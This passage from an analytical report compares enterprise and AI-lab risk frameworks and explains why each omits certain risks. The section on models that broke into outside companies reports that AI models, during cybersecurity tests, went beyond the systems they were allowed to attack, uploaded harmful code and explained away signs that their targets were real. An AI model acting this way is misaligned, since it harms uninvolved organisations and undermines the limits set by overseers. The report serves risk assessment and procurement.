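Some ratings are generous. The Big Four are rated "named" for weapons because KPMG describes misused AI as a threat to human life, and for loss of control because one PwC page lists AI going rogue. Changing both to "absent" would raise the number of "absent" ratings from 11 to 13.

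The entries in NIST's column depend heavily on the wording of its documents. Its main framework tells companies to evaluate their AI for seven qualities. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists reliability, security, privacy and fairness among them, which cover most of the business risks. The later profile for generative AI includes weapons, but its more than 200 actions are only suggestions.

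The table has no column for ISO/IEC 42001 or Microsoft's framework. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each company to assess its own risks, so every cell would depend on the company. Microsoft covers both halves of the table, but in separate documents for different readers.

The two halves also differ in how things go wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks in which a model fails at something people want, as when it produces false outputs, from risks in which it succeeds at something they do not want, as when it helps with a weapon. A company that tests whether a product works will come across failures, but it will find a dangerous ability only if someone decides to look for it.

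### Counts from larger samples

A seven-column table might give a misleading picture of the field. The largest collection of risk lists is the AI Risk Repository, a database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It began in August 2024 with about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026).

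The researchers searched academic databases, asked experts which documents they had missed, and copied each risk as originally presented. They then sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024, updated 2025), an earlier edition covering 65 documents, gives the share of documents that mention each subdomain.

| Subdomain | Share of documents |
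|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| AI that is not capable or robust enough | 56% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% |
| False or misleading information | 37% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 37% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% |

Weapons and cyberattacks come up almost as often as privacy, and AI pursuing its own goals comes up more often than false information. General writing on AI risk therefore covers these subjects, and consultancies, analysts and vendors had plenty of lists to borrow from when they wrote their frameworks. The average document mentioned only eight of the 24 subdomains, though, and the broadest mentioned 19.

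These percentages measure how many documents mention a risk, not how serious it is or whether anyone has to act on it. Counting individual risks would be even less informative, because a document that lists ten kinds of offensive language adds ten entries to the database, while one that just lists "biological weapons" adds one. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the risks in the database but appears in 33% of the documents, while weapons and cyberattacks account for 5% of the risks but appear in 57%.

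Laws and official policies look more like the enterprise frameworks. The MIT team and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped over 1,000 governance documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* lists security flaws, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency among the most widely covered subjects, and risks from interactions between AI systems among the least covered.

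A language model did the sorting, and the researchers did not use its results for one category, "governance failure", because it had misinterpreted the category too badly. Most of the documents are American, and the MIT AI Risk Repository describes the patterns as indicative. They still suggest that a company which takes its list of risks from the law will get something close to the lower half of the table.

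An older study, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), compared eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China with 16 company policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line without using language models and sorted the risks they found into 314 detailed categories. They grouped the company policies into 13 sets.

All 13 sets mentioned privacy violations and harassment. Only six explicitly covered the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, and none covered AI that disempowers workers, although a 2023 American executive order did. Governments, like the enterprise frameworks, named far more risks than they required anyone to act on. The EU's laws and their explanatory passages mentioned 23 broader categories of risk, but the AI Act's mandatory requirements covered only seven.

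The study is now mainly of historical interest, since companies have rewritten their policies and the executive order was rescinded in January 2025. It covered usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, and deliberately excluded the laboratories' frontier safety frameworks. It therefore cannot show how seriously a laboratory took the dangers of its own model.

### Models that broke into outside companies

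In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Configuration mistakes had given the models access to the real internet.

After OpenAI reported in July that its own models had broken into another company, Anthropic found its first three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In one, a model uploaded harmful code to a public software library, and the code ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

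CBS News reported Meta's case on August 5 in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google's models entered three companies' systems in May but reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved at all three companies. A shared tester can evidently spread one mistake to several laboratories, much as AIUC warned about shared assurance providers.

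In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. After learning more, it concluded in September that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

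A company choosing an AI supplier in early 2026 could have taken these questions from the frameworks:

| Framework | Question before purchase | What the answer might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | What did the laboratory find when it tested the model's hacking ability? | The model could break into systems, though not whether it would do so without permission |
| Laboratories' frameworks | Has the model reached a threshold for cyberattacks or loss of control? | Much the same, where the laboratory had such a threshold |
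| IBM Atlas | Could an agent act against human values or company policy? | Little, unless the supplier had test results to share |
| NIST | What will we do if a supplier's AI fails? | Nothing about the model, though the buyer would have a plan |
| Gartner | Can we inspect and stop an agent's actions? | Nothing about the supplier, though the buyer could restrain its own agents |

Applying the Big Four's principles would have led only to general questions about security and reliability. The accord requires laboratories to stop their models from hacking, but it came after the incidents. Among the laboratories' frameworks, Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks but not loss of control.

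None of the frameworks includes the question that would have been most useful, which is whether the model stops when it finds signs that it has left the area where it may work. AIUC-1 comes closest, but it covers ability rather than behaviour. It would be unfair to expect a pharmacy chain to think of this test, because Anthropic had not tested for the behaviour properly either. Its pre-release audits gave no warning, and it had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

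Better purchasing questions would also not have helped the companies whose systems the models entered, because those companies had no part in the tests, whichever AI suppliers they had chosen.

### Why catastrophic risks drop out

Four explanations could account for the gaps in the upper half of the table. All four could be true, but they lead to different predictions about which risks a framework will include.

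**The harm falls on outsiders.** Suppose a company's use of AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is:

1/1,000,000 × $1 trillion = $1 million a year

The company can lose at most $10 billion, because that is all it is worth. Its own expected loss is:

1/1,000,000 × $10 billion = $10,000 a year

A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year and removes the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $1 million a year. It would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $10,000, so buying it would leave the company $40,000 a year worse off. If 1,000 companies were in the same position, society's expected loss would be $1 billion a year, but each company's own expected loss would still be $10,000.

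Chin uses "reach" for the difference between harm to the people involved in an activity and harm to others. Chin classes weapons misuse as harm to those involved, which seems wrong from a buyer's point of view because the victims of an attack have no connection to the company that bought the software.

This explanation is incomplete, because enterprise frameworks do cover some harm to outsiders. Every enterprise framework in the table includes bias, which can harm outsiders such as job applicants. The likely reason is that discrimination is illegal, so the employer may have to pay for it. Data leaks also hurt customers first, but privacy law makes them expensive for the company too. Frameworks therefore seem to omit harm to outsiders mainly when no law or contract makes the buyer pay for it.

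A framework can include risks that the buyer cannot control. IBM's Atlas lists 16 risks from training data, even though a company that rents a model cannot change that data. The pharmacy chain cannot remove a model's knowledge of biology either, but a buyer can respond to a risk it cannot control by choosing another supplier.

**Loss of control is hard to measure**, partly because a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic says that how to build evaluations representative of real use is an open research problem.

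Catastrophic risks are hard to measure, which explains why so few of their cells are marked "tested", but not why so many are marked "absent". A framework can name a risk that nobody can measure. Most name fairness, for example, although it has several competing definitions. For weapons, the laboratories have already done tests, so a buyer only has to ask for the results.

**No product addresses the risk.** Analysts need a market to describe and consultancies need a service to sell, which may explain why their frameworks omit some risks. PwC once warned about autonomous weapons and AI going rogue but had few services that addressed them. Model theft fits this explanation quite well. It mainly threatens laboratories, which few buyers will ever run, but protecting software from theft is an established business, and four of the five enterprise frameworks at least name the risk. None of the five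 names automated AI research, and nobody sells corporate buyers a remedy for it.

At least one set of general controls, the Unified Control Framework, goes further than IBM, NIST or the Big Four. It includes a control called "implement AI alignment validation system" and links it to AI pursuing its own goals, which shows that such a control can be written in a form that a company could adopt. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 proposed safeguards from 13 documents, including this framework.

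The accord tests the commercial explanation. Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, which creates paying customers for checks on biological threats and hacking. If the lack of a product was the main obstacle, accounting firms should start including these risks in their frameworks during 2027. If the firms sell the audits but leave their advice to ordinary clients unchanged, the first explanation will look stronger, because those clients still would not pay for the harm.

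On present evidence, liability explains the most about which risks the frameworks include and omit. It accounts for why every enterprise framework includes bias and privacy while hardly any include a pandemic. It also affects what sells, since companies buy products to avoid costs they expect to bear. Automated AI research can't help us choose between the four explanations, because all of them predict that frameworks for buyers will leave it out.

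### What the laboratories leave out

The laboratories' column is just as lopsided, with a test or control for every catastrophic risk and "absent" for every business risk. Bias, privacy violations and everyday mistakes affect far more people today than weapons do, and some are model-level risks that only a laboratory can fix.

Suppose 500 employers rent the same model to sort job applications, and the model slightly favours applicants from expensive universities. Each employer can measure the bias and stop using the model, but cannot retrain it. An applicant rejected by one employer may also be rejected by the other 499, which would be less likely if 500 different managers read the application. The argument that a pharmacy cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model applies equally here, and it makes the laboratory responsible for the bias.

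Small mistakes can also add up to a large loss without ever counting as a catastrophe. If a model gives 100 million answers a day and one in 10,000 contains an error that costs somebody $50, the errors cost $500,000 a day in total.

100 million × 1/10,000 × $50 = $500,000 a day

That is about $180 million a year, far more than society's expected loss of $1 million in the earlier example. OpenAI's governance framework sets a damage limit of $1 billion for a single incident. The total would pass that amount after six years, but no single mistake would come close to it.

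The laboratories can answer that they deal with these harms elsewhere. Anthropic says it handles harms outside its policy through usage rules and other research, and every company policy in the AIR study addressed privacy. Keeping the documents separate also makes sense. Few people would want a laboratory to stop training a model because it had made up a refund rule, and a framework that covered every fault might draw attention away from weapons.

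Usage rules are a weak substitute, however, because they restrict the customer, not the laboratory. An employer who obeys a rule against using the model to discriminate could still do so unknowingly if the model is biased. The laboratories' frameworks, unlike usage rules, commit the laboratory to testing for certain risks and acting on the results. A buyer who wants a similar commitment on bias or accuracy has to look for it in other documents or negotiate it.

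The ten rows also omit job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few companies. Slattery and colleagues found concentration of power in 41% of documents. This risk concerns the laboratories directly, but none of the three laboratories' frameworks sets a threshold for it.

### Dividing the work between providers and deployers

Both sides can defend their gaps by arguing that providers should handle model-level risks and deployers should handle deployment-level risks, so a framework written for one group does not need to cover the other's work. On this view, the two halves of the table complement each other, and the blank cells reflect specialisation.

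There are good reasons to leave tests for weapons misuse to the model's developer. If a thorough test costs $1 million and 10,000 customers rent the model, having every customer repeat it would cost $10 billion and teach them little. It would also be dangerous, because the tests may involve detailed knowledge of weapons and models without their usual safeguards. The EU's rules divide duties between developers and customers in roughly the same way.

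Deployers know things that no laboratory can. The pharmacy chain knows which medicines its customers ask about, who can see their prescriptions and when a pharmacist is on duty. A laboratory that tried to anticipate all these details would do it badly.

Some facts about the break-ins also support the argument. The models were running without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic later tested those safeguards and found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. An ordinary customer would have had that protection by default.

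The argument assumes that laboratories and deployers each do their part and that each can tell whether the other has, but neither assumption is reliably true. In SaferAI's comparison with other industries, the frameworks of twelve AI companies had a median score of 18%, and Chin describes risk management downstream of the frontier models as even less mature. The laboratories' frameworks also exclude bias that comes from training, which deployers cannot correct.

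Providers are also slow to tell deployers about problems. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and decided it did not need to disclose them publicly. Google confirmed them in September, after a newspaper reported them. A company that signed a contract for Gemini in August would have had no way of knowing about them. Google may have had good reasons, since the mistake happened during an outside firm's test and not in a product. But a buyer that relies on the provider to manage model-level risk needs to know when the provider finds a problem.

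The division therefore works best for weapons misuse, because the danger lies almost entirely in the model and its safeguards. The provider can test for it, and the deployer mainly has to obtain the results and leave the safeguards on. The division works less well where the harm depends on both the model and its deployment.

### Agents with wide permissions

An AI agent that can send emails, spend money and run software combines the two kinds of risk, because its tendencies come from the provider and its permissions from the deployer. A reckless model that can only write text may do little damage, as may a careful model with access to everything. A reckless model with wide access is dangerous, and neither company sees both the recklessness and the access.

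The instructions in Anthropic's tests had not specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, an omission that a deployer could easily make. After the break-ins, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the incidents with changes. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

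The two experiments changed different things, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a warning that restrains one model may not restrain another. A company that writes careful instructions for its agent cannot know how well they will work unless the provider has tested that model in similar conditions, and the provider cannot test every set of permissions its customers might choose.

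In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A company could not treat 30% as a forecast for its own agent, but it could reasonably conclude that it should not rely on the model's judgment alone.

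Permissions create problems even when a model behaves sensibly at every step. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that a series of individually authorised steps can produce an outcome that nobody approved. Suppose the pharmacy chain lets an agent read customers' orders, write summaries and email suppliers, and a manager approved each permission for a good reason. If a supplier asks why sales of one medicine have risen, the agent might read the orders, summarise them and email the supplier a list of patients.

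Checking every combination of an agent's tools soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, even ignoring the order in which it uses them. A deployer can review 20 permissions in an afternoon but cannot review every combination, so it has to limit what the agent can reach and monitor what it does.

Responsibility also becomes unclear. In the pharmacy's case, the provider could rightly say that the chain gave the agent too much access, and the chain could rightly say that a well-designed model would have treated patients' names as private. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when those systems cause harm. Their paper proposes a scheme for solving this, so they have some interest in describing the problem as severe, but the pharmacy's dispute would be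 hard to settle under any of the frameworks in the table.

Commenting on the break-ins in a report carried by PBS, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, similarly said that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have, which actions need approval and how people keep agents within scope. Gartner's guardian agents and AIUC-1's limits on tools address these matters, and they are probably the enterprise frameworks' most useful contribution to preventing loss of control.

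A contract could cover some of what the division of labour misses. The provider could promise to disclose how its model behaves when a task has no permitted solution and tell customers promptly about any break-in during testing. The deployer could promise to keep a list of the agent's permissions, leave the provider's safeguards on and report any action outside the agent's job. Those reports would let the provider learn whether the same model was misbehaving for several customers, which no single deployer could discover.
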